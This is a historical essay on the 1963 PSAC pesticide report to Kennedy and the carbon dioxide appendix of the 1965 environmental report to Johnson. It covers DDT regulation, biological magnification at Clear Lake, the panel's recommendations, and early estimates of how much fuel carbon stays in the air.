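# The 1963 Pesticide Report and the 1965 Carbon Dioxide Warning: Early Risk Advice to US Presidents

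## Presidential science advice and the two hazards before the reports

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was a group of mostly outside scientists who advised US presidents from 1957 to 1973. Two of its reports are early cases of experts warning a president about slow, widespread harm from something the economy had come to rely on. *Use of Pesticides* (1963, the pesticide report) advised President John F. Kennedy that the country should aim to stop using poisons that last for years in soil and living tissue, such as DDT. *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965, the 1965 report) advised President Lyndon B. Johnson that burning coal, oil and gas could change the climate by the year 2000. The government stopped licensing DDT in 1972, but in 2022 the Supreme Court was still deciding how much power the government had to limit carbon dioxide. There are several rival explanations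 for this difference, and which one is right affects what to expect from expert warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) now.

### How PSAC worked

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) grew out of a committee that President Harry Truman set up in 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization. On 29 November 1957, eight weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, President Dwight Eisenhower enlarged that committee and moved it into the White House. About half of its studies under Eisenhower dealt with national security. The Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975) describes a body of eighteen members with no operating responsibilities. It could study a matter and give an opinion, but it could not order a department to act.

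*Advice and Dissent* (1974), by Primack and von Hippel, describes how the committee worked. Members served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month. Their chairman was the president's special assistant for science and technology, usually known as the science adviser, who worked full time in the White House. Jerome Wiesner held the post under Kennedy and Donald Hornig under Johnson. From 1962 the adviser's staff of a dozen or so scientists was called the Office of Science and Technology. The main purpose of the system was to give the president and the Budget Bureau a second opinion on the departments' technical advice, which was sometimes self-serving. President Richard Nixon abolished both the committee and the office in early 1973.

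The pesticide report ends with a list of PSAC's sixteen members at the time. Most were physicists, chemists or engineers, and only two held posts in biology or medicine. This imbalance mattered less because ad hoc panels did most of the detailed work. The chairman appointed a panel for each new question, typically combining a few PSAC members with outside specialists, and several hundred scientists served on these panels over the years. Each panel heard experts from government, universities and industry and wrote a report, which the full committee reviewed before it went to the president.

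Primack and von Hippel use the pesticide study as their example in the chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*. Its panel had nine members. Three came from PSAC, including the chairman, Colin MacLeod, a professor of medicine at New York University. Four more were academics, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The other two were the director of Connecticut's agricultural research station and a conservationist from the Massachusetts Audubon Society. The 1965 study was larger. Its panel, led by the Princeton mathematician John Tukey, divided the subject among eleven subpanels, each of which wrote an appendix. The oceanographer Roger Revelle led the five scientists who wrote Appendix Y4, on carbon dioxide. One of the five, Joseph Smagorinsky, worked for the Weather Bureau, so not all of the "outside" scientists came from outside the government.

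The president decided whether to publish a report. In short statements at the front of the two reports, Kennedy and Johnson each gave the report's general interest as the reason for releasing it. Advice that a president did not release could stay private, and in *Toward an Open Advisory System* Primack and von Hippel call this confidentiality the feature of the system that most needs reform.

### DDT and the agencies that regulated it

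In 1939 the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered that DDT kills insects. It worked on a wide range of pests, from malaria mosquitoes to the cotton bollworm, and Müller won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1948. Chemical companies searched for similar compounds. By June 1962 the Department of Agriculture had approved almost 500 pesticides, in more than 54,000 formulations, and that year Americans spread roughly 350 million pounds of insecticide over about 5 percent of the land in the 48 contiguous states.

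DDT is a chlorinated hydrocarbon, as are dieldrin, aldrin, chlordane and heptachlor. In the early 1960s Americans used more of these, by weight, than of any other class of pesticide. They are called persistent pesticides because they stay toxic in soil, water or living tissue long after spraying, and their half-life in soil is measured in years. The other large family of insecticides, the organic phosphorus compounds, includes parathion. These compounds had poisoned many people outright, but most of them break down fairly quickly. DDT had low immediate toxicity to humans, and people who swallowed a lot of it usually showed no ill effects. The worry was about exposure to small amounts over a long time.

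Persistence also allows biological magnification, the rise in a chemical's concentration from one step of a food chain to the next. The panel's example in the pesticide report was Clear Lake in California, where the water contained 0.02 parts per million of TDE, a close relative of DDT. The plankton contained 5 parts per million, 250 times as much. Fish that ate the plankton had hundreds to thousands of parts per million in their fat, and grebes that ate the fish died. (The grebes' fat contained somewhat less than the fish's, so the concentration need not rise at every step.) Measuring the water alone would have given little idea of the danger to the birds.

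Two federal laws divided responsibility for pesticides between two departments. The Department of Agriculture registered a pesticide for sale across state lines if its staff reviewed the company's data and saw no undue hazard to people or domestic animals from use according to the label. For use on food crops, the company also had to show that the product left no residue on the crop. If some residue did remain, the department waited to register the product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, had set a tolerance, the largest residue the law allows on a food. When the FDA had no data on humans, its rule was to divide the lowest dose that had any effect on the most sensitive test animal by a hundred.

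Federal regulation of pesticides had some large gaps. If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a product, the company could demand registration "under protest", and the department then had to grant it. Buyers could not learn this from the label. The FDA had no authority over mothproofed blankets, lawn sprays or household insecticides, because they were not food. Staff reviewing applications mainly considered harm to people and domestic animals, so a pesticide could be approved even if normal use killed fish and birds. The federal government also had hardly any control over how buyers used pesticides.

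The Department of Agriculture also had a conflict of interest, Primack and von Hippel point out, because the law required it to promote American farming as well as regulate pesticides. Its county agents had joined the chemical companies' salesmen in urging farmers to spray, and it ran mass spraying campaigns of its own. A president who wanted to know whether the country was using too much DDT would normally have asked this department.

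### *Silent Spring* and its route to the White House

*Silent Spring*, by the biologist and popular nature writer Rachel Carson, ran in *The New Yorker* in June 1962 and came out as a book that September. Carson argued that DDT spreads through air and water, collects in the bodies of animals, and reaches people in milk, eggs, meat and fish. Because DDT lasts so long, by the time anyone discovered that it harmed humans, it might be too late to do much about it. Carson therefore pressed for tests of whether pesticides cause cancer, genetic damage or birth defects. Few such tests existed. The harm to wildlife was already clearer, since spraying had wiped out local bird populations and killed fish in nearby streams. The articles started a national argument before the book came out. A *New York Times* headline from July 1962, reprinted in American Heritage's *Rachel Carson and Silent Spring* (2026),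 called the season a "noisy summer". Spokesmen for farming and the chemical industry attacked Carson fiercely.

The government already had some expert advice on pesticides. The National Academy of Sciences, an honorary society that also answers technical questions for federal departments, had set up one committee on pesticides and human health and another on pesticides and wildlife. Primack and von Hippel judge the committees' reports brief, superficial and undocumented. The wildlife committee gave two pages to losses from farm spraying. It could publish nothing without the unanimous approval of the relevant subcommittee.

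Carson's articles reached PSAC through Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist in his first term as a member. At the next monthly meeting he handed out copies and urged the committee to investigate for itself, but no panel followed at once. At a press conference on 29 August 1962, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he had told the Department of Agriculture or the Public Health Service to look more closely at pesticides. Kennedy replied that they were already doing so, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book", which was not yet on sale. The Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* includes the exchange and the recording, and presents the PSAC inquiry as Kennedy's own idea after he had read the excerpts. In Primack and von Hippel's account, Garwin pressed for the inquiry first, and Wiesner appointed the panel once the president had shown concern. The two accounts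 are compatible, and both trace the inquiry to the magazine articles. Primack and von Hippel think this was typical, and that the advisory system rarely found important new issues on its own.

The panel worked for about eight months. It called Carson as a consultant and questioned her for most of a day. Afterward, members thought her much more moderate than they had expected from the dramatic passages of her book.

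### Carbon dioxide before 1965

Carbon dioxide had no register like the Department of Agriculture's register of pesticides. Burning any fuel that contains carbon produces this colourless, odourless gas, which was harmless to breathe at the concentrations found in the air. The case for concern rested on physics and chemistry. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023) traces the history of that science back to the 1850s.

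Sunlight passes almost freely through carbon dioxide and warms the ground. The ground gives off heat as infrared radiation, which carbon dioxide absorbs and partly sends back down, so more of the gas should mean a warmer surface. The Irish physicist John Tyndall established the physical basis for this in 1859, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first numerical estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1900 another Swede, Knut Ångström, objected that in his laboratory a small amount of the gas seemed to absorb all the infrared it could, so adding more would change little. Water vapour, which is far more plentiful in the air, also appeared to absorb at the same wavelengths. Arrhenius answered that the upper atmosphere is very dry and that extra carbon dioxide would still have an effect there, but nobody had the data to settle the question.

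Gilbert Plass, an American physicist who worked on infrared radiation, settled the question in the 1950s. With better instruments he could separate the absorption lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour, and he found that they overlap only in part. In his 1956 American Scientist article, *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate*, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3.6°C of warming. The public could have known of his work too, since Time reported his forecast of 1.5°F of warming per century in *Invisible Blanket*. There was also reason to think that warming would set off further changes. Around 1930 the US Navy physicist E. O. Hulburt had pointed out that a rise of a few degrees would affect snow fields and put more water vapour into the air, which would trap more heat. Because snow is bright, losing it lowers the Earth's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects.

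Scientists also disagreed about how much of the carbon dioxide from fuel stays in the air, a share now called the airborne fraction. In 1940 the British engineer Guy Callendar had concluded that nearly all of it stayed, because the deep ocean turns over so slowly. In 1957 Revelle and the physicist Hans Suess, working partly from measurements of radioactive carbon, suggested that the ocean might have taken up most of the carbon dioxide from fuel since the industrial revolution. They still took the emissions seriously, calling them part of "a large scale geophysical experiment" in which people were returning to the air and sea, within a few centuries, carbon that rocks had stored over hundreds of millions of years.

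No one yet had a good record of carbon dioxide in the air. Revelle arranged for the gas to be included in the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort of 1957–58, and in 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began precise daily measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. By 1965 he had shown that the concentration was rising and that about half of the emitted gas remained in the air, a result between Callendar's and that of Revelle and Suess.

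Some people close to PSAC were already talking about the problem. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had served with Revelle on an earlier PSAC panel. In April 1961 he told an audience at a Tennessee science fair that the Earth was warming by about 1°C a century and that this would melt the ice caps "in a fairly short time". Oreskes and colleagues also found a 1962 draft by PSAC's international panel, which included Revelle, on human activities that might irreversibly change the environment on a world scale. One example was carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

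The fullest statement before the 1965 report came from a private body, the Conservation Foundation of New York. In March 1963 it brought together seven people, among them Keeling, Plass, the Swedish meteorologist Erik Eriksson and an aerial photographer, to work out what was known. They estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would raise the average temperature of the atmosphere by 3.8°F (about 2.1°C). This was little more than half of Plass's figure from a few years earlier, which suggests how rough such estimates were. The group had few doubts about the direction of the change. It expected melting ice to raise the sea and flood low-lying land, and warmer water to move the fisheries. The concentration of carbon dioxide was growing by about 0.7 parts per million a year, or 0.2 per cent.

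The group also considered natural processes that might cancel the rise. Trees could store more carbon in their trunks, and the ocean could absorb more. But at the emission rates of the time, the ocean would need thousands of years to come into balance, and the air would still end up with more carbon dioxide than it held in 1963. The members found no process they were willing to rely on. They thought the effects would matter to later generations rather than their own. Keeling later joined Revelle's subpanel for the 1965 report.

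## What the 1963 report found and recommended on pesticides

The pesticide panel heard from industry and government as well as from Rachel Carson. Scientists from the chemical companies told its members how safe their products were and how much they cost to develop. Officials from the Department of Agriculture refused to discuss the relative merits of different pesticides. Primack and von Hippel write in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that the members soon agreed on a view rather different from the usual one in government and industry. They believed that even a "safe" pesticide could have serious drawbacks, which always had to be weighed against its benefits.

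### The benefits the panel granted

The panel began the pesticide report by acknowledging the benefits of pesticides. Along with machinery, fertilizer and better crop varieties, they had helped farmers in developed countries grow so much food that famine was unknown there. They also provided the unblemished apples and sweet corn that shoppers expected. Meat cost less because fewer cattle died of tick fever. In poorer countries, insecticides had limited malaria, typhus and yellow fever by killing the insects that carry them, and in some places had wiped these diseases out. The panel called other uses, such as ridding kitchens of roaches and golf greens of fungus, "very desirable but nonessential".

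However, these benefits might not last, because more than 100 established pests had already developed resistance to at least one chemical that used to kill them, and resistant mosquitoes passed the trait to their offspring. The panel concluded that the country had to keep using pesticides, but it also wanted assurance that small exposures over many years would not harm people, which nobody could yet give.

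### What people were absorbing

Most of the 350 million pounds of insecticide that Americans used in 1962 went onto farms, forests and wetlands. About 45 million pounds of pesticide a year went onto towns and around homes, and sales of aerosol "bug bombs" exceeded one per household. Much of the DDT spread beyond where people applied it. Chemists had found it in most major American rivers, in groundwater, in migratory birds and in the oil of fish caught far out at sea, at concentrations from less than 1 part per million (ppm) to more than 300 ppm.

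People also carried DDT. Americans who did not work with it had an average of 12 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products in their fat, or roughly 100 to 200 milligrams per adult. Recent studies in England and Germany had found an average of 2 ppm. There were no figures for children. The panel thought food had probably contributed to the build-up, even though residues in food were rarely above the legal tolerance. Each tolerance applies to a single food, so it does not directly limit how much a person stores after eating many such foods for years.

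Whether 12 ppm did any harm was much less clear. A small group of volunteers took up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day for months. The DDT in their fat rose to an average of 270 ppm, more than twenty times the ordinary American level, and researchers saw no ill effects in 18 months of observation. This is fairly good evidence that such doses of DDT do not poison people quickly, but poor evidence about cancer or birth defects, which might take decades or another generation to appear and which a study of so few people could easily miss. The pesticide report states that such limited studies could not predict the long-term effects of DDT, let alone those of other pesticides.

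Immediate poisoning was easier to count. About 150 Americans died each year from the misuse of pesticides, and about half of them were children exposed by accident at home. In California, a committee appointed by the governor reported that 3,000 children a year swallowed pesticide, and that farm chemicals had caused 1,100 cases of occupational illness in 1959. The panel did not attempt a national figure for such cases. California used a fifth of the country's pesticides, but its count of children can't simply be multiplied by five, because accidents at home don't necessarily rise with the tonnage sprayed on fields. Many cases of poisoning also look like common illnesses, and most doctors did not know how widespread the chemicals were.

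No one knew much about mixtures of pesticides either. Some pairs of organic phosphorus insecticides together had ten times the effect of either one alone, while early FDA tests on mixtures of chlorinated hydrocarbons, the group that includes DDT, had found only additive effects. Most Americans presumably carried traces of several pesticides, and the panel could find no federally sponsored research on how doctors might recognise the less obvious effects of exposure.

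### Harm to wildlife

The evidence on animals was much stronger. Bird mortality had approached 80 percent in areas heavily treated with DDT against Dutch elm disease, with heptachlor against the imported fire ant, and with aldrin or dieldrin against the Japanese beetle. These were extreme cases, and the panel noted that losses from ordinary farm spraying were more scattered and less well documented.

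Fish died at lower doses. In 1954 and again in 1956, foresters in New Brunswick sprayed half a pound of DDT per acre against the spruce budworm and nearly eliminated a whole year's young salmon in the Miramichi River. The stream insects that young salmon eat also disappeared and did not return within two years. In British Columbia, spraying a pound per acre killed nearly all the coho salmon in at least four major streams, although the sprayers had tried to keep the DDT out of the water.

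That last case was important for the panel's argument because it showed that better training and clearer labels would not be enough: some wildlife had died after programs "carried out exactly as planned". Unlike cattle, wild animals could not be kept off treated land until the residues broke down. Birds also moved quickly into areas where spraying had killed the previous birds, so a treated wood could kill one wave after another.

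DDT could reach animals that nobody had sprayed, such as robins. After crews treated elms in Wisconsin and Michigan, leaves carrying DDT fell to the ground. Earthworms ate the leaves, survived and stored the DDT, and robins died after eating the worms. *Environmental Effects of DDT* (Buckley, 1986) reports up to 18 ppm of DDT in the soil of treated areas and 53 to 204 ppm in the worms. A resistant animal can therefore be more dangerous to its predators than one that the poison kills at once.

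### The Clear Lake calculation

Clear Lake, in northern California, was the panel's main example of biological magnification. Hayes (2024) calls it the first documented instance. The local mosquito abatement district put TDE (also called DDD) into the lake in the late 1940s to kill swarms of gnats. The gnats came back after several years, and the district used stronger doses in 1954 and 1957. The lake once had about 1,000 pairs of grebes, diving birds that feed mainly on fish. According to Time's *Return of the Grebe*, only 20 pairs remained.

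The magnification at each step is the concentration at one stage divided by the concentration at the stage before. The panel gave only a range for fish. Buckley gives single figures from the original 1960 study by Hunt and Bischoff, with a somewhat higher value for plankton (tiny drifting organisms).

| Stage | Panel's figure, ppm | Multiple of previous stage | Figure in Buckley, ppm | Multiple of previous stage |
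|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.02 | | 0.02 | |
| Plankton | 5 | 250 | 10 | 500 |
| Fat of plankton-eating fish | hundreds to thousands (all fish) | about 20 to several hundred | 903 | 90 |
| Fat of predatory fish | included above | | 2,690 | 3 |
| Fat of grebes | somewhat less than fish | below 1 | 2,134 | 0.8 |

In the second set of figures, the concentration in the grebe is about 107,000 times that in the water (2,134 ÷ 0.02). On the panel's figures, the concentration in fish fat would be 5,000 times that in the water even at the bottom of the range, 100 ppm.

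The fish and grebe figures are for fat, where TDE collects, while the plankton figure appears to be for the whole organism, so the increase from plankton to fish looks larger than it was. If fat made up a tenth of a fish's weight and held nearly all of its TDE, the whole fish would contain about 90 ppm, which is 9 times the level in plankton instead of 90. The apparent fall from fish to grebes is also uncertain. If the grebes ate mostly the smaller, plankton-eating fish, their 2,134 ppm should be compared with the 903 ppm in those fish, and the concentration more than doubled.

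Fish can also absorb DDT directly from water. Buckley quotes a later experiment in which trout spent 84 days with a little DDT in their water, their food, or both. Fish exposed only through water reached 72,000 times the concentration in the water, while those exposed only through food reached 1.8 times the concentration in the food. The fish still took in more DDT from food, because the food contained so much more of it. The largest jump in concentration thus tends to come when the chemical first passes from water into living tissue. At Clear Lake, mercury may also have contributed to the grebes' deaths.

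The pesticide report expresses less alarm about human food, because most of it comes from a chain of only two or three links, which people can control. For instance, the government limited residues in cattle feed to keep those in meat and milk within acceptable levels. According to the panel, farm food contained excessive residues only because of accidents or misuse, while wild animals could be harmed even by spraying done as experts recommended. Fish and shellfish were a partial exception, since commercial fishermen could not control what upstream farmers used.

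### Laboratory tests and other ways to kill pests

Animal experiments gave more reason for concern about people, especially over chemicals other than DDT. Rats that ate food containing 5 ppm of DDT developed changes in the liver but no tumours. DDT had no effect on their reproduction at 10 ppm, but at 50 ppm fewer of their young survived nursing. Dieldrin was far more harmful. The FDA found liver damage in mice at 0.5 ppm in the diet and four times the usual frequency of liver tumours at 10 ppm. In a small experiment on pregnant dogs, all 14 nursing puppies died, even though the mothers had stopped receiving dieldrin before nursing began.

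These figures measure the concentration in food, so they are not directly comparable with the 12 ppm of DDT in Americans' body fat. They also come from mice and dogs, which may not respond as people do. Nobody had studied whether chlordane and heptachlor, both heavily used, built up in the human population.

The panel then considered alternatives to chemical spraying. Since 1888 the Department of Agriculture had imported more than 500 species of insect-destroying organisms, of which about 36 had worked at least partly. Parasites and predators seldom kill all of their prey, because they would then starve, so enough pests usually survive to damage the crop. Pests can also become resistant to natural enemies, as Australian rabbits were becoming resistant to the myxomatosis virus. Newer methods looked more promising. Scientists had eliminated the screwworm fly from Florida by releasing huge numbers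 of sterile males, whose matings produced infertile eggs. The panel wanted much more work of this kind, but it did not claim that farmers could stop spraying yet.

### How the government judged safety

The panel most sharply criticized the quality of the evidence behind federal decisions. To show that a pesticide worked, companies submitted experiments with proper controls and large enough samples, but the evidence on safety was weaker. Until 1954, it consisted of testimony at public hearings, and the FDA could not compel reluctant witnesses to testify. A change in the law that year required better data, but the panel still considered the experiments behind some tolerances inadequate.

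The FDA's rule of setting a tolerance at a hundredth of the lowest dose with any effect was often cautious, but it depended on someone having tested low enough doses. Chlordane, for example, damaged the liver at 2.5 ppm and had some chronic effect at the lowest level anyone had fed to animals. Applying the rule to 2.5 ppm would give a tolerance of 0.025 ppm. If 0.1 ppm would also have damaged the liver, the true margin of safety would be 4, not 100. (These numbers only illustrate the rule and are not the actual tolerance.) The President's Science Advisory Committee listed four compounds, dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor epoxide and chlordane, that had tolerances although no experiment had found a dose without effect. The FDA had begun to reassess several tolerances by the time the panel reported.

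Correcting a mistake was also difficult. The FDA did not lower a tolerance unless it believed it could prove in court that the hazard was greater than it had previously determined. Protest registration also shifted the burden of proof from the company to the government, which had to disprove the company's claims, according to a committee comment printed with Buckley's case study.

Food testing and the review of government spraying also had weaknesses. The FDA tested food in interstate trade, but many states did not test systematically. Data from some states showed residues well above the federal tolerance on 3 percent of fresh fruit and vegetables in wholesale markets. A Federal Pest Control Review Board had examined government spraying since 1961, but its members came from the same departments that ran the programs, and it used no outside consultants. It had often asked for extra safeguards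 but had never recommended stopping a program.

The panel also doubted that some of those programs should aim for eradication. Eradicating fire ants or gypsy moths takes more poison over more land than controlling them, and the panel thought control gave the same economic result. Eradication could succeed when officials acted early, as they had three times against the Mediterranean fruit fly in Florida, but it had failed for years against long-established pests. In 1962 the federal government spent about $20 million on pest control over more than 4 million acres, and none of the money paid for field studies of the spraying's environmental effects.

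### The recommendations

The panel arranged its recommendations in five lettered groups. In Group A, which covered measurement, it recommended that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare find out how much pesticide infants and adults carried, and whether pesticides crossed the placenta or entered human milk. The department was also to build a permanent network with other departments to monitor air, water, soil, wildlife and fish, and to help the states pay for testing their own food.

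Group B dealt with the safety of current practice and contained most of the contentious advice. The FDA was to finish its review of tolerances quickly. A new panel, chosen from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences, would then re-examine the toxicity data, starting with heptachlor, methoxychlor, dieldrin, aldrin, chlordane, lindane and parathion. DDT was not on this list. The report's main objection to DDT was that it lasted and spread, a problem that a better tolerance would not solve.

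The panel also called for clearer responsibility among the departments, including regular review of federal spraying. It asked the three secretaries concerned to define their roles in registering pesticides that did not appear on food but touched people's skin or harmed wildlife. It thought the health department should make decisions clearly related to health, such as those on mothproofed blankets, and the Interior Department should help review products that might affect fish and wildlife.

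Under C, on research, the panel wanted the government to keep shifting funds from chemicals that kill almost everything to ones that kill only the target pest and then break down. It wanted toxicity tests to cover at least two generations of at least two warm-blooded species and to check for effects on fertility, birth defects and tumours. Carson had demanded similar tests in *Silent Spring*. The panel also wanted pesticides tested in combination with common drugs, such as sedatives and steroid hormones, and proposed grants to train more toxicologists and ecologists.

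In recommendation D, the panel asked Congress to abolish protest registration, with public hearings as a possible route of appeal, and to require a registration number on every label. It also asked Congress to state that the pesticide law protected fish and wildlife, and to include money in each federal spraying program to study its side effects.

In its last recommendation, E, the panel called for public education about both the benefits and the dangers of pesticides. It credited Carson by name, writing that people had generally been unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until *Silent Spring* appeared.

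### "Reasonable doubt" and the goal of elimination

Two passages in group B went further than the rest. In one, a single line in a list of tasks for the government's revised advisory and coordinating bodies, the panel recommended that these bodies review pesticide uses and, after evaluating the hazard, restrict or disapprove a use "on a basis of 'reasonable doubt' of safety". An official could then act by showing reasonable doubt about a pesticide's safety, without proving that it caused harm. This was close to the reverse of protest registration. The difference was very large for chronic effects, because proof of harm might take decades to gather, and residues would be in the soil and in people in the meantime.

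The panel did not define how much doubt was reasonable, or say whether great benefits could outweigh it. It held that pesticide use had to continue, so it cannot have meant the standard literally. The panel had found so few good studies of long-term safety that a literal standard might have removed almost every pesticide from sale. A more workable reading comes from its discussion of registration, where it suggested removing a compound once an equally effective and less hazardous substitute existed. Doubt would then count most heavily against chemicals that farmers could do without. The panel also paired the standard with a forum for appeals and, perhaps more importantly, left "reasonable doubt" out of the changes it asked Congress to make in the law.

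In the other passage, the panel recommended "orderly reduction" in the use of persistent pesticides so that residues would stop accumulating. As a first step, it said, federal agencies "might" restrict wide-scale use of persistent insecticides, except where necessary against disease-carrying insects, and press the states to do the same. The panel then went further: "Elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal."

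The recommendation sets no deadline and does not name DDT or any other chemical, so it is vaguer than Buckley's later summary of it as a recommendation to phase out DDT over a short period. The panel did not ask for a statutory ban. It set a goal, suggested a first step within the government's own power, and exempted the use with the strongest claim to save lives.

The reasoning behind the goal was sound, though. Careful spraying can limit the immediate dose, but it cannot stop a chemical that lasts for years from spreading through air, water and animals. Buckley reports that more than half of the DDT sprayed from the air typically drifted outside the target area. Such drift would be a local and temporary problem if the pesticide broke down in days.

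The panel's advice was weak on what would replace the persistent chemicals. Persistence and immediate toxicity are separate hazards, and a rule aimed at one can make the other worse. Organic phosphorus insecticides, for example, were less persistent but had a record of poisoning people. The panel hoped for compounds that were both short-lived and selective, and thought them a reasonable goal for research, but it did not work out what would happen if farmers gave up DDT before these were ready. In *Banned*, Davis calls the worldwide spread of organic phosphorus pesticides in the decades after the DDT ban a tragic irony, because Carson and the toxicologists had recognised that they were far more toxic to people and wildlife.

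### What the panel knew, suspected and left to others

The panel had direct evidence that DDT had spread around the world and into human fat, that heavy spraying had killed large numbers of birds and fish, and that careless use of pesticides was killing people. It had also reviewed the data behind the tolerances and found that some were not based on adequate experiments.

The panel suspected that pesticides caused chronic harm to people but had not established it. It had evidence of tumours in mice, dead puppies and exposure across most of the population, but almost no long-term human studies, and it used words like "potential" and "may eventually". Press accounts could be less careful. The Harvard Crimson, whose university employed two of the panel's members, reported that the scientists had found "needless danger to public health" and left out the goal of eliminating persistent pesticides.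 The panel's caution was justified, because more than twenty years later Buckley could still find no clinical or epidemiological evidence that approved uses of DDT had harmed people. The evidence of harm to wildlife grew stronger. In 1963 the panel did not yet know that a breakdown product of DDT thinned the eggshells of eagles, ospreys and pelicans, so that whole populations declined without any mass die-off of adult birds.

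The panel wrote that society must decide how to balance benefits and risks. It expected the decision to be uncomfortable and to need revision as circumstances and knowledge changed. It therefore wanted the government to publish all the data behind registrations and tolerances, so that outside scientists could check them. But the panel also made some value judgments itself. It ranked malaria control above unblemished roses and decided that doubt about safety should count against a pesticide. By making elimination the goal, it also told Kennedy which way it thought the balance should tip.

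## What the 1965 report calculated and advised on carbon dioxide

Two and a half years after the pesticide report, the President's Science Advisory Committee published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a far longer study of pollution in general. Its 317 pages covered sewage, farm waste, mining waste, detergents, smog and pesticides. Carbon dioxide was a small part of the report. Roger Revelle's subpanel wrote a 23-page appendix on it, one of eleven, while the appendix on better ways to control pests had 66 pages.

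A year before the 1965 report, the Task Force on Environmental Pollution (1964) had reported to Johnson that fossil fuels were altering the atmosphere "on a global scale". In January 1965 Johnson kept the task force going as a PSAC panel. The White House release issued with his *Statement by the President in Response to Science Advisory Committee Report* (1965) credits fourteen panel members with fifteen months of work, which presumably includes their time as a task force.

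The main text of the 1965 report also mentions carbon dioxide, starting on the first page of its introduction. Oreskes and colleagues quote a passage from its discussion of where pollution comes from, and the main text also includes recommendations on the gas. Hudson (2025), in *60 years ago today*, is therefore not quite right to treat one paragraph on page 9 as the main text's only coverage of the gas. The calculations, however, are all in the appendix.

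### How much of the gas stayed in the air

Revelle's subpanel first estimated how much carbon dioxide came from burning fuel. It used United Nations statistics on the world's annual production of coal, lignite, oil and natural gas, and assumed a carbon content for each. For coal, it assumed 75 percent. Burning a ton of carbon produces 44/12, or about 3.7, tons of carbon dioxide, because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms. The 1,805 million metric tons of coal mined worldwide in 1962 therefore produced about 5.0 billion tons of carbon dioxide (1,805 million × 0.75 × 44/12). With the other fuels included, the total was 11.5 billion tons for 1962 and 53 billion tons for 1958 through 1962.

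At an assumed concentration of 300 parts per million (ppm), the atmosphere held about 2,350 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 1950. Five years of burning had thus produced 2.25 percent of that amount, or 0.45 percent a year. If all the carbon dioxide from burning had stayed in the air, the concentration would have risen at that rate.

If all the carbon dioxide emitted had stayed in the air, the concentration would have risen by 0.45 percent a year. It rose about half as fast. Keeling and his co-workers had measured carbon dioxide almost continuously with infrared instruments at Mauna Loa and the South Pole, both far from chimneys and traffic. They took some 15,000 measurements, each accurate to about 0.1 ppm, and could estimate the trend about a hundred times more accurately than anyone before them. From 1958 through 1963, carbon dioxide in the air rose by 1.36 percent, which the subpanel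 gave as an average of 0.23 percent a year. Dividing 0.23 by 0.45 gives the airborne fraction, the share of emissions that stayed in the air, as 51 percent.

This result is a little less exact than it looks, because a total rise of 1.36 percent matches 0.23 percent a year only over about six years, and the subpanel also described the measurements as covering five. Over five years the rise would be 0.27 percent a year and the airborne fraction 60 percent. The Air Conservation Commission of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also reported in 1965, thought only about a third of the gas would stay in the air, according to Oreskes and colleagues. The biochemist Arie Haagen-Smit served on both that commission and Tukey's panel.

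The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2015) points out that a fraction below one means the ocean and land must have been absorbing carbon dioxide on balance. If they had been giving off more than they took in, the concentration would have risen faster than fuel burning alone could explain, but it rose more slowly.

The main text states that burning fuel was adding 6 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year to the atmosphere, while the appendix gives 11.5 billion. The smaller figure appears to count only the gas that remained in the air. A rise of 0.23 percent on 2,350 billion metric tons is 5.4 billion metric tons, or 6 billion American tons.

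### The carbon-14 check

Half of the gas had disappeared from the air. To investigate where it had gone, and whether another source was also adding carbon dioxide, the subpanel used carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Half of any amount decays in roughly 6,000 years, so coal and oil, which are millions of years old, contain none. Burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and the dilution can be measured in tree rings. This is called the Suess effect, after Hans Suess, who discovered it.

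By 1950 fossil fuels had produced carbon dioxide equal to about 10 percent of the amount in the atmosphere. If all of it had stayed there and mixed with nothing else, the share of carbon-14 would have fallen by about 9 percent. Tree rings showed a fall of only 1 to 2 percent, known as the Suess effect. The fuel carbon must therefore have mixed with a much larger pool of carbon in water, plants and soil. The subpanel estimated the size of the pool by dividing the 10 percent by the Suess effect. With an effect of 2 percent, which it thought most probable, the pool, including the atmosphere, held five times as much carbon as the atmosphere alone. With an effect of 1 percent, it held ten times as much.

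However, a reservoir can swap carbon atoms with the air without gaining many. Sea water's chemistry strongly limits how much extra carbon dioxide the water absorbs. When the amount in the air rises by 12.5 percent, the amount in the water that exchanges carbon with it rises by only about 1 percent.

For one row of its results, for example, the subpanel assumed a pool the size of five atmospheres, with one in the air, one in plants and soils, and three in the upper ocean. The air gained about 5 percent, half of the fuel carbon, so the upper ocean gained 5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.4 percent. For a reservoir of three atmospheres, this comes to 1.2 percent of one atmosphere, or 12 percent of the fuel carbon. Plants and soils must have taken the remaining 38 percent.

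The subpanel estimated overall that the ocean had taken up about 15 percent, a much smaller share than Revelle and Suess had suggested in 1957. Over a few decades, only the top few hundred metres of the ocean exchange gas with the atmosphere. The whole ocean contains nearly sixty times as much carbon dioxide as the air and would absorb most of any addition, but this would take hundreds or thousands of years. The weathering of rocks was also too slow to remove much of the gas soon. Weathering releases calcium and magnesium, which eventually lock carbon dioxide into limestone, but fuel burning was producing the gas about a hundred times faster than weathering released these metals.

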